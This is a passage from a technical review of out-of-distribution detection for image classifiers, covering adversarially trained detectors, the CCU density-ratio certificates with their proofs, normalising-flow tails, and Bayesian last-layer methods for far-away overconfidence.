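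These images look different from the training noise. At a factor of 8.1, every original value above 0.12 becomes 1, so about 88% of the values are at the maximum and the picture is mostly white. At 45.3, about 98% are. The plain and ACET networks for CIFAR-10 were therefore tested on different pictures, which makes ACET's 3.4% hard to compare with the plain network's 99.9%. CIFAR-100 gives a fairer comparison because the median factors were equal, and there the share fell from 99.8% to zero. On SVHN, however, a network trained against worst-case noise still classified half of these nearly white images as house numbers with almost full confidence.

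### Why a low score under attack is only evidence

The formula for ACET contains a true maximum over the ball, but the training loop uses the highest confidence found in 40 steps. The final test uses 200 steps and can also miss the maximum, so the mean of 11.2% is only a lower limit on the average worst-case confidence.

Training can flatten the output until a gradient search stalls, so the loss can fall because the search no longer finds the remaining peaks in confidence. Neither the training loss nor a test with a similar attack can show whether confidence is actually low throughout the ball. The search also covers only balls around noise, so even a perfect search would establish nothing about other images, such as a photograph of a chimpanzee.

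The published ATOM and ACET models that Meinke and colleagues re-attacked in 2022 show how misleading such evidence can be. ATOM selects difficult outliers for training, alters some of them with an attack, and gives the classifier an extra class for them. The two ACET models also came from the ATOM paper, where they were trained on Tiny Images instead of noise, so Meinke and colleagues did not re-attack any of the 2019 noise-trained networks.

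The new attack combined several searches. One took 500 steps from each of five random starts. Another ran for 200 steps and halved its step size whenever confidence did not rise. It started from a lower-contrast version of the image, from random points in the ball, and from copies with a little noise added, in case the gradient at the original image was zero. A third search used no gradients and queried the network 5,000 times per image. Meinke and colleagues also retrained models with both methods, using the original code with OpenImages, a different architecture and a training radius of 0.01.

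The table gives results within the 0.01 ball, with the other CIFAR dataset as outliers. "Published" models are from the ATOM paper and were trained for the larger radius of 8/255.

| Training set | Method | Version | Accuracy | AUC | Adversarial AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | Published | 95.2% | 93.7% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | Retrained | 93.6% | 78.3% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | Published | 91.5% | 91.2% | 80.5% |
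| CIFAR-10 | ACET | Retrained | 93.4% | 86.0% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | Published | 75.1% | 64.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | Retrained | 68.3% | 78.3% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | Published | 74.4% | 79.8% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | Retrained | 73.0% | 73.0% | 1.4% |

The published ACET model for CIFAR-10 had an adversarial AUC of 87.6% on SVHN and 95.0% on classrooms, so the training objective can produce resistance to strong attacks. Its accuracy was about four points lower than that of a network trained with outlier exposure on the same Tiny Images. The retrained ACET model had almost no robustness. For ATOM on CIFAR-100, the published model failed, while the retrained one was fairly robust but nine points less accurate than a network with ordinary training.

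Robustness varied just as much between outlier sets for a single model, so testing on only one set could be misleading. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs, which experimenters crop or shrink to fit the small CIFAR format. The retrained ATOM model for CIFAR-10 had an adversarial AUC of 98.4% on the shrunken scenes and 12.1% on the cropped ones. On new images from OpenImages, the collection it had trained on, it reached only 22.3%.

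### Detectors since 2022

Later work has mostly used a harder test, in which the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8/255, about three times the 0.01 allowed in the Tübingen experiments. In many of these tests, the attacker may alter ordinary images to look like outliers, as well as outliers to look like ordinary images. The resulting AUC is not comparable with the adversarial AUC above, which leaves ordinary images unaltered. Many of the detectors in this later work also rank images by a separate score instead of the classifier's confidence.

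In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested the earlier defences this way with CIFAR-10 and found that almost all of them did worse than random guessing. Some of the original evaluations had attacked the classifier's label instead of the detection score. The paper's own method, ATD, passes features from a classifier trained to resist attacks to a discriminator, a second network that separates known from unknown inputs. The discriminator trains on attacked ordinary images, attacked outlier photographs, and artificial outlier features from a generator trained to fool it.

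RODEO instead tries to make better training outliers. It finds words close to a class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and uses an image generator to turn training pictures into pictures of those things. It then trains a classifier with an extra outlier class on attacked versions of the original and generated pictures. Mirzaei and colleagues tested RODEO and ATD with a 1,000-step attack on both the in-distribution and outlier images, and averaged the results over a range of outlier sets. On CIFAR-10, RODEO had an AUC of 69.5% and ATD 69.1%. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where RODEO had 64.7% and ATD 54.8%. Without an attack, both scored about 93% to 94% on CIFAR-10 and 88% on CIFAR-100.

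*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) reports much lower scores for ATD. Its method penalises confidence on outliers, as outlier exposure does, and also penalises how much an attack can change the output probabilities. The second penalty applies to ordinary images as well as outliers, because in a small two-dimensional example, training against attacks on only one of the two gave no protection on the other. The table shows the AUC the paper reports for CIFAR-10 classifiers with CIFAR-100 as outliers. ALOE is an earlier method that resembles ACET but also attacks the ordinary images during training.

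| Method | No attack | Outliers attacked | Ordinary images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 91.4% | 49.8% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| ALOE | 73.8% | 53.7% | 50.8% | 31.9% |
| ATD | 80.1% | 60.5% | 53.6% | 35.0% |
| HALO | 83.4% | 67.5% | 66.9% | 48.9% |

Without an attack, the three methods with some robustness on both sides all do worse than plain outlier exposure. HALO is the best of the three in every column, but it is still seven points below outlier exposure in the first column. When both sides are attacked, HALO does about as well as guessing on these close outliers. It scored between 55.0% and 77.1% on the other five outlier sets.

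ATD scored between 35% and 46% on five of the six sets, and 95.5% on MNIST. Weak results are harder to see in an average that includes easy sets such as MNIST. This may explain much of the gap to the 69.1% in the RODEO comparison, where more than half of the outlier sets were different. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also retrained ATD in their own set-up, and a large difference between two training runs is unsurprising given the ATOM results. Their attack took only 40 steps, so a stronger attack might lower all the scores in the table.

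Two other recent methods train without outlier photographs. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports an AUC higher than ATD's by 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 points on CIFAR-100. These are averages over five attacks and one condition without an attack, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from robustness to attacks.

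In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) present ROSS, a method that leaves the network unchanged. It adds random noise to an input 25 times, takes the median of the detection scores, and gives a bonus to familiar-looking inputs whose score stays stable. Under an attack that changes each pixel by up to 8/255 to raise the score, the best version had an AUC of 58.8% on CIFAR-10 and 44.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.8% and 5.7% for plain confidence. This attack targeted the score before smoothing, which is easier to withstand than an attack on the score the detector uses. Stoica and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained defences may still be better against stronger attacks.

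In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) report the highest figures, for a method called AROS. Under attacks of size 8/255 on both known and unknown images, they report an AUC of 80.1% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 67.0% for the reverse pair. The best earlier result they cite for the first pair was 37.8%. AROS treats an image's features as the starting point of a system that changes over time. Training encourages known images to settle at one point and artificial outliers at another far from it, so that a slightly altered input drifts back to where the original would have settled.

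The method draws on stability theorems from control theory, but these don't provide a certificate. They guarantee that a system returns to its resting point from some neighbourhood, but they don't give the size of that neighbourhood or the number of brightness steps it corresponds to in the original picture. The return to the resting point also flattens the output around each input, and the same flatness made ATOM look robust under weak attacks. Mirzaei and Mathis used several strong attacks, including one with 1,000 steps, but the 80.1% is still an upper limit on the worst-case AUC.

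## How does a density model make low confidence provable?

Hein and colleagues proved a distance guarantee for radial basis function networks but left open whether a neural network could have a similar one. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) proves one for ReLU networks that have an extra step after the softmax. The method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), estimates how typical an input is of the training data and of outliers. Where the outlier estimate is much larger, CCU replaces the network's probabilities with nearly uniform ones.

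### Mixing the softmax with the uniform distribution

A probability density describes how tightly data cluster around each point. CCU contains a density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ for in-distribution inputs and a density $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ for outliers. It assumes that an outlier carries no information about the class, so every class gets probability 1/K if the input is an outlier. Weighting both cases by how likely they are gives

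$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x)\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{net}}$ is the network's softmax output and λ is the assumed number of outliers per ordinary input. Meinke and Hein suggest choosing λ based on how harmful an overconfident prediction would be, but set it to 1 in their experiments. For a given input, the formula multiplies every class probability by the same factor and adds the same constant, so the class with the highest probability never changes.

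Write ρ for the density ratio $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The softmax output can't exceed 1, so

$$\text{confidence} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1 + K\rho/\lambda}{1 + \rho/\lambda}.$$

This limit does not depend on the network, so it holds even if the network's own confidence tends to 100% far from the data, as the theorem on ReLU networks predicts. To certify low confidence, it is enough to show that ρ is small. With ten classes and λ = 1, a limit of 11% requires a ratio of at most about 0.011, so the outlier density must be at least about 89 times the in-distribution density. ProoD, a later method, keeps the formula but replaces the densities with a certified detector.

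### Why the outlier Gaussians must be wider

Both densities are Gaussian mixtures, sums of bell-shaped bumps with different centres and widths:

$$p_{\text{in}}(x) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{-d(x,\mu_k)^2 / 2\sigma_k^2}, \qquad p_{\text{out}}(x) = \sum_l \beta_l\, e^{-d(x,\nu_l)^2 / 2\theta_l^2}.$$

The centres are $\mu_k$ and $\nu_l$, the widths are $\sigma_k$ and $\theta_l$, and d is a distance. Meinke and Hein use 100 bumps in each mixture.

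Far from all the centres both densities are tiny, but they affect confidence only through the ratio of in-distribution density to outlier density. A wide Gaussian fades more slowly than a narrow one, so if every outlier Gaussian is wider than every in-distribution Gaussian, this ratio tends to 0 and confidence tends to 1/K. If the in-distribution Gaussians were wider, the ratio would grow without limit and the model would become as overconfident as the network alone.

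In a simple example, the input $x$ is a single number, there are two classes, and each mixture has one Gaussian. Both Gaussians are centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 for the data and 2 for outliers. The ratio of the data density to the outlier density is then $\rho = 2e^{-3x^2/8}$. The factor of 2 appears because the outlier Gaussian is twice as wide, so its peak is half as high.

| x | Density ratio | Confidence limit |
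|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 83.3% |
| 1 | 1.375 | 78.9% |
| 2 | 0.446 | 65.4% |
| 3 | 0.068 | 53.2% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 50.2% |

With this extra step, the one-unit ReLU network described earlier would have at most 50.01% confidence at x = 5, instead of 99.3%.

At x = 0 the limit is 83.3%, so in one dimension the method also lowers confidence on ordinary data. This effect disappears in high dimensions. For a single pair of Gaussians with the same widths and 3,072 input values, the ratio at the centre is 2 to the power 3,072, so the network's confidence there is unchanged. The limit also drops abruptly. With ten classes, it falls from 99% at a distance of 75.3 from the centre to 11% by 75.4. Typical draws from the narrower Gaussian lie about 55 from the centre, well inside the distance where the drop occurs.

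### A distance adapted to the images

Ordinary distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how different two images are. Meinke and Hein instead use

$$d(x,y) = \lVert C^{-1/2}(x-y) \rVert,$$

where C is the covariance matrix of the training images, which records how much the pixels vary and how they vary together. Differences of a kind that is common among training images count for little, and rare kinds of difference count for a lot. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so photographs differ mainly in broad areas of light and dark and only slightly in fine speckle. An image of random noise is full of speckle and therefore lies very far from all of them.

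The data barely vary in some directions, which would make distances along them extremely large. Meinke and Hein therefore raise any variance below one millionth of the largest to that level. A step in the least variable direction then counts at most 1,000 times as much as an equal step in the most variable one.

### Joint training

The mixture formula and the two densities together describe how likely each labelled image is, so training can maximise that likelihood directly. With N training images $x_i$ and M training outliers $z_j$, the quantity to maximise is

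$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i) + \log p(x_i)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_j \Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p(k \mid z_j) + \log p(z_j)\Big],$$

where p(x) is the weighted average of the two densities. The terms in p(x) fit the Gaussians to the images. The remaining terms reward correct labels on training images and uniform probabilities on outliers. Without the densities they would reduce to outlier exposure.

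Meinke and Hein took their training outliers from Tiny Images and used 20,000 of them to set the starting positions of the outlier Gaussians. The density terms are far larger than the classification terms, so the Gaussians needed a learning rate of only 0.00001. They also had to be trained without weight decay. The objective doesn't keep the outlier Gaussians wider than the in-distribution ones, so after every update the training code widens any that is less than twice as wide as the widest in-distribution Gaussian.

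### The distance guarantee

Theorem 3.1 gives the distance from which every class probability is at most (1 + ε)/K, for any chosen ε. For an input z, let x* be the nearest training example, μ the in-distribution centre nearest to z relative to its width σ, and ν the centre of the outlier bump that is highest at z, with width θ and weight β. Define Δ = θ²/σ² − 1, which is positive because the outlier Gaussians are wider. The guarantee holds if

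$$d(z,x^*) \;\ge\; d(x^*,\mu) + d(\mu,\nu)\left[\frac{2}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right] + \frac{\theta}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\sqrt{2\log\left(\frac{K-1}{\epsilon\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sum_k \alpha_k}{\beta}\right)}.$$

The square root counts as zero if the logarithm is negative. The factor λ appears in the paper's appendix but not in its main text, an omission that makes no difference when λ = 1. Expecting more outliers shortens the required distance.

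Both printed versions also omit the 2 in front of the logarithm, although the proof includes it. The one-dimensional example shows that it is needed. If the nearest training example is at 0 and ε = 0.1, the target confidence is 55%. The printed formula gives a distance of 2.00, where the limit on confidence is still 65.4%. With the 2 restored, the distance is 2.83, slightly more than the 2.78 required.

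The proof starts from the confidence limit above, which is at most $\frac{1}{K}(1 + (K-1)\rho/\lambda)$, so it is enough to show that ρ ≤ ελ/(K−1). Replacing every exponential in the numerator with the largest one and keeping only a single bump in the denominator bounds ρ from above by a fraction that depends on the distances from z to the two centres μ and ν.

By the triangle inequality, the distance from z to ν is at most the distance from z to μ plus the distance between the centres. Writing D for d(z, μ), the exponent of the fraction is then at most

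$$-D^2\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\right) + \frac{d(\mu,\nu)\,D}{\theta^2} + \frac{d(\mu,\nu)^2}{2\theta^2}.$$

The coefficient of D² is negative because θ is larger than σ, so the squared term outweighs the other terms when D is large enough. Solving the quadratic inequality gives a sufficient value of D. Applying the triangle inequality again converts this distance from the centre μ into a distance from the nearest training example, which adds the term d(x*, μ).

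The factor in square brackets explains why Meinke and Hein enforce a large difference in width. It multiplies the distance between the centres by 1.24 if the outlier Gaussian is twice as wide, but by 11.7 if it is only 10% wider.

### The ball guarantee

Corollary 3.1 bounds confidence throughout a ball of radius R around an input $x_0$. It uses the same confidence limit as before, with ρ replaced by

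$$b = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{-\underline{d}_k^2 / 2\sigma_k^2}}{\sum_l \beta_l\, e^{-\overline{d}_l^2 / 2\theta_l^2}}.$$

Here $\overline{d}_l$ is the distance from $x_0$ to the outlier centre $\nu_l$ plus R, and $\underline{d}_k$ is the distance from $x_0$ to the in-distribution centre $\mu_k$ minus R, or 0 if that is negative. The numerator is computed as if the input had moved a distance R straight towards every in-distribution centre, and the denominator as if it had moved R straight away from every outlier centre. Usually no single point meets all these conditions, so the bound is conservative. In the one-dimensional example, a ball of radius 1 around x = 4 covers the inputs from 3 to 5. The highest limit at any of these points is 53.2%, at x = 3, but the corollary gives 66.8% for the whole ball.

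The calculation needs only the distances from $x_0$ to the 200 centres, however large the network is. Since b increases with R, one can also use bisection to find the largest radius that keeps b within a chosen confidence limit.

### Attacks on 200 noise images

Meinke and Hein tested the ball guarantee on 200 images of uniform random noise for each of five training sets, the usual four plus Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They computed the largest ball around each noise image in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the minimum. That limit is 11% for ten classes and 1.1% for a hundred. They then attacked ten methods inside these balls, with 500 steps from each of 50 starting points. An attack succeeded if it found an image that scored as more familiar than the median in-distribution image.

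Six methods failed on every noise image for every training set: the plain network, outlier exposure, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance, an ensemble of five networks, and evidential deep learning, which replaces the softmax. The table gives the attack's success rate against the other four. The "GAN" method trains a second network to generate artificial outliers close to the data.

| Training set | Dropout sampling | GAN | ACET | CCU |
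|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.0% | 43.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.5% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 73.5% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 89.5% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

CCU was bound to do well here because its own certificates determined where the attacks could search, so the other methods' failures are more informative. The balls are large, and some of the images the attacks found look quite different from the original noise, but none of the balls contained a training or test image.

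ACET's good results depended on its training outliers. The version that did well was trained on worst cases found around Tiny Images. Another version, trained on uniform noise with an l-infinity radius of 0.3, failed on 95.5% of the noise images for SVHN, 64.5% for CIFAR-10 and 96.5% for CIFAR-100. Meinke and Hein explain that the l-infinity balls used in its training overlap little with balls in the covariance distance. Robustness in one shape of ball therefore did not carry over to the other, even on the same kind of noise.

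Low confidence on noise helps only if the classifier is more confident on ordinary images. On the CIFAR-10 test set, 529 of the 10,000 images received less than 11% confidence, so a threshold at the certified limit would reject them along with the noise. If confidence reached the certified limit in every ball, the AUC would be 94.7% for CIFAR-10, 98.7% for CIFAR-100 and 99.9% for SVHN. The attacks never raised confidence to the level of the least confident test image, and the measured AUC was 100% on all five training sets.

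### Test error and ordinary outliers

| Training set | Plain | Outlier exposure | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.8% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| SVHN | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 24.7% | 25.9% |

Meinke and Hein's conclusion that CCU loses no test accuracy is fair for four of the training sets, but on CIFAR-100 the error rose by 2.6 percentage points. The mixture formula can't change a label, so the increase must come from training the network.

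On ordinary outliers without an attack, CCU performed about as well as outlier exposure. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the AUC was 94.2% for CCU, 95.3% for outlier exposure and 87.3% for the plain network. For a digit classifier tested on handwritten letters, it was 92.0% with CCU and 95.8% with outlier exposure. On images with shuffled and blurred pixels, the two methods were within half a percentage point of each other for four of the five training sets, but for CIFAR-100, CCU reached 94.6% and outlier exposure 86.9%. On uniform noise, CCU scored 100.0% for every training set, and outlier exposure scored between 97.6% and 100.0%. Any benefit from the Gaussians thus seems to be mainly on noise, while low confidence on photographs comes mostly from the training outliers, as it does in outlier exposure.

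### Where the certificates fail

Meinke and colleagues later wrote that Gaussian mixtures are not powerful enough for complex image tasks, so CCU gives no guarantee close to the training data. A photograph of a chimpanzee has much the same broad patterns of light and dark as one of a dog. If the mixtures can't distinguish the two, the density ratio is high for both and the limit on confidence is close to 100%.

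Bland images could also be a problem. A Gaussian is highest at its centre, and an average of many photographs is a smooth, greyish picture, so such a picture may lie closer to the centre than any real photograph does. The density ratio would then leave the network's confidence on that picture unchanged, and only the outliers used in training would keep the confidence low.

CCU's balls are also the wrong shape for most attack tests, which limit the change to each pixel. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried to convert its certificates to l-infinity balls. If all 3,072 values of a small colour photograph change by 0.01, the ordinary distance is $0.01\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.55. In the covariance distance, the same change can be as large as

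$$R = 0.01\sqrt{\frac{3072}{c_{\min}}},$$

where $c_{\min}$ is the smallest variance in C. The conversion has to assume that the whole change lies in the direction in which training images vary least, because an attacker might choose that direction. The resulting ball encloses all the permitted changes but also a huge number of other images, and over so large a region the corollary can't exclude high confidence.

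CCU's guaranteed AUC was 0.0% on every outlier set that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried, even on uniform noise, where its adversarial AUC was still 100.0% under their attacks. They stress that the conversion causes the 0.0% on noise, but on photographs the classifier itself was vulnerable. Attacks within the 0.01 ball reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUC to 23.3% on CIFAR-100 and 14.8% on SVHN, and also made it overconfident on the chimpanzee. When CCU was trained on digits and attacked within a radius of 0.3, its adversarial AUC on handwritten letters was 3.1%, compared with 31.4% for the plain network.

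### Why not a more powerful density model?

Normalising flows and variational autoencoders model images much better than Gaussian mixtures do. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image into a list of numbers resembling draws from a simple base density, usually a Gaussian. The density of the image then follows exactly:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

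The last term accounts for how much f stretches or compresses space around x. Meinke and Hein rejected these models because there was no direct way to control their densities far from the training data and they were already known to fail on outliers.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers from SVHN. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had roughly 2 to the power 3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, also wrongly gave the house numbers higher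 density. Averaging five flows didn't help. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of the pixel values. House-number images have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, near its peak. The explanation relies on an approximation and on flows that stretch space equally everywhere, but it correctly predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the problem as most pronounced for outliers that are simpler than the training images.

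CCU uses a ratio of two densities, so if both models assign higher densities to simple images, this bias might partly cancel out. A certificate would still require a proven bound on the ratio for every input far from the training data.

### Flows with controllable tails

Later research has made it easier to control the tails of flows, meaning their behaviour far from the training data. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) defines a random quantity Z as heavy-tailed if large values are common enough to make the average of $e^{tZ}$ infinite for every positive t. Student's t distributions have heavy tails, while Gaussians have light ones. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (2019) proved that if there is a limit on how much a flow stretches distances when it generates data, its output cannot have a heavier tail than its base density. This applies to common designs such as Glow. The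 paper proposed flows whose base density adjusts its tails during training.

One could therefore build a CCU-like classifier from an in-distribution flow with a Gaussian base and an outlier flow with a Student's t base, so that the outlier density has the heavier tail. The tail theorem alone would not be enough to prove low confidence far from the data, because it concerns the total probability far from the centre, and a density can have a high, narrow spike there that contains little probability. A proof becomes possible if the stretching in both flows has an upper and a lower limit. The formula for log p(x) then bounds both densities at every point, and the ratio of the in-distribution density to the outlier density tends to 0 far from the centre. But the distance at which the bound becomes useful depends on the most extreme stretching, which can multiply from layer to layer, so for a deep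 flow that distance could lie far outside the range of possible images.

Most of this research has had other aims, such as modelling extreme values. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* changes the tails through the transformation instead of the base density. *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference* (2025) shows that when a layer mixes coordinates with different tails, the heaviest tail dominates, so the paper sets the tails separately for each mixture component. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) still starts from the same limit on what standard flows can do with a Gaussian base.

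### Densities on learned features

Another way to avoid modelling pixels is to fit the density to features, the shorter list of numbers that a network computes just before its logits. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, combine a flow on the features with the softmax output. If n is the feature density multiplied by a fixed constant, the probability of class k is

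$$p_k = \frac{1 + n\, p_{\text{net},k}}{K + n}.$$

This is CCU's formula with a constant in place of the outlier density, so the method needs no training outliers. Charpentier and colleagues prove that for a ReLU network, n tends to 0 along almost every ray, so every class probability tends to 1/K. The proof assumes that the density has bounded derivatives and that the features don't become redundant in any linear region. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't specify how far from the data confidence becomes low or bound confidence over a ball of inputs.

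The CIFAR-10 experiments agree with the theorem. The outliers furthest from the data were images whose pixel values had not been scaled down to the range from 0 to 1. On these, the new method's area under the precision-recall curve was 94.9%, compared with 89.2% for an ensemble and 49.7% for dropout sampling. On SVHN images with pixel values in the normal range, the ensemble did best with 82.5%, followed by the new method with 77.8% and dropout sampling with 73.1%.

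*Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (2022) also relies on a constant far from the data. It replaces the linear function in each region of a ReLU network with a Gaussian fitted to the nearby training data, then adds the same small constant to every class. Where the Gaussians are close to zero, the constant dominates and the classes get nearly equal probability.

*Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2023) multiplies the logits by a feature density scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which shrinks the gaps between logits where the density is low. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 79.8% for a plain network, and its running time was almost the same. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 88.2% to 91.0% with SVHN as outliers and from 74.5% to 80.4% with CIFAR-10. Bui and Liu acknowledge that the details of the density model matter. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution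 Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) found that scaling all feature vectors to the same length before fitting a flow greatly improved detection of far outliers.

Bui and Liu prove that the output becomes uniform as the features move infinitely far from those of the training data. But an unfamiliar picture can have familiar features. Their training encourages the network to keep two feature lists no further apart than their inputs, which limits the effect of small changes but doesn't stop very different pictures from having the same features. Charpentier and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their own method, in which a classifier that learns to recognise shapes may keep no information about colour, and its density would then probably not reflect a change of colour.

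## Do Bayesian networks and altered output layers cure far-away overconfidence?

A ReLU network's confidence tends to 100% far from the data because, for a fixed set of weights, one logit eventually grows faster than the others. A Bayesian network averages the predictions of many sets of weights that fit the training data, and the fastest-growing logit can differ between them. Other methods keep a single set of weights and change the output layer. The proofs below are all asymptotic, so unlike CCU's theorem, they don't give a distance at which confidence becomes low.

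### Uncertain weights in the last layer

With two classes, a network needs only one logit f, the gap between the classes. Its confidence is σ(|f|), where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The last layer computes f as $w^\top \phi(x)$, a weighted sum of the features φ(x). *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* replaces the fixed weights w with a Gaussian distribution that has mean μ and covariance Σ. The logit then has a Gaussian distribution too, with mean $\mu^\top\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. The average of σ over a Gaussian has no simple formula, but a standard approximation gives a confidence of σ(|z|), where

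$$z = \frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}.$$

If μ is the trained weights, the numerator is the ordinary logit. The denominator is at least 1, so it can lower confidence but cannot change the label.

The Gaussian comes from a Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining. Its mean is the trained weights and its covariance is

$$\Sigma = \left(H + \tfrac{1}{\tau^2} I\right)^{-1}.$$

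H measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights, so weights that the data determine precisely get a small variance. τ² is the variance assumed before seeing any data. A larger τ² lowers confidence everywhere, including on ordinary inputs, so in the experiments it is chosen to balance correct labels on held-out images against low confidence on uniform noise.

### Why the limit need not be one half

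Far out along a ray, the input tx stays in one linear region, where the features are $\phi(tx) = tUx + c$ for a fixed matrix U and a fixed vector c. The mean of the logit and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to t, so their ratio settles down:

$$|z| \to \frac{|\mu^\top U x|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\, (Ux)^\top \Sigma\, (Ux)}}.$$

This is finite, so confidence stays below 100%. It is zero, giving a confidence of one half, only if the average logit doesn't grow in that direction.

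In the one-unit network from earlier, the single feature equals x for positive x, and the last weight is 1. If that weight has a standard deviation of 1, confidence tends to 83.1% as x grows. The limit is 96.1% with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 99.97% with 0.2, so the network can remain overconfident far from the data even when the last weight is treated as uncertain.

Very far from the training data, almost every sampled set of weights gives one class nearly 100%, so the average for a class approaches the share of samples that predict it. In the example with a standard deviation of 1, the weight is positive in 84.1% of samples, close to the 83.1% from the approximate formula. Far-away confidence therefore measures how much the samples agree, and they need not split evenly between the classes.

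The paper also proves an upper bound that doesn't depend on the direction:

$$|z| \le \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance in any direction of weight space. It states this bound for the limit, but the inequalities in the proof hold for any features, including those of the training images. The bound on far-away confidence can therefore never be lower than the classifier's confidence on its own training data. If the classifier is 99% confident about a training image, the bound is at least 99%. The actual limit in a given direction may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is.

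A second theorem covers Gaussian distributions over the weights of all layers, using a linear approximation of how the network's output depends on those weights. It too guarantees only that confidence has a limit below 100%, and only for two classes.

### Scaled noise and ordinary outliers

The two-class experiments in *Being Bayesian* used the two classes in each dataset that the classifier confused most. On uniform noise multiplied by 100, the plain networks' mean confidence was between 98.8% and 100.0%. The last-layer Laplace approximation lowered this to between 50.6% and 67.5%. It also lowered confidence on the test images, from 99.9% to 79.4% for the digits and from 96.3% to 76.4% for the CIFAR-10 pair. The AUC was still at least 93.6% in all four tasks.

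The paper then tested networks with all the classes, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The table gives the AUC for ordinary outliers and for noise multiplied by 2,000.

| Training set | Outliers | Plain | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 89.2% | 92.0% |
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 97.2% |
| SVHN | Scaled noise | 11.9% | 99.6% |
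| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 10.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 2.8% | 99.9% |

The improvement on scaled noise is large for three of the training sets, but on ordinary outliers it is at most 2.8 points. On MNIST the method fails even on scaled noise, where its mean confidence is 99.9%. If each sampled network is nearly certain that far from the data, this average means that nearly all of them predict the same class. The paper nevertheless concludes that all its Bayesian methods perform well far from the data.

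An approximation over all the layers did much better on the MNIST noise, with a mean confidence of 55.6% and an AUC of 97.3%. But on the CIFAR-10 noise its AUC was 87.6%, compared with 100.0% for the approximation over the last layer alone. Treating more weights as uncertain doesn't reliably improve the result.

### What a single Gaussian leaves out

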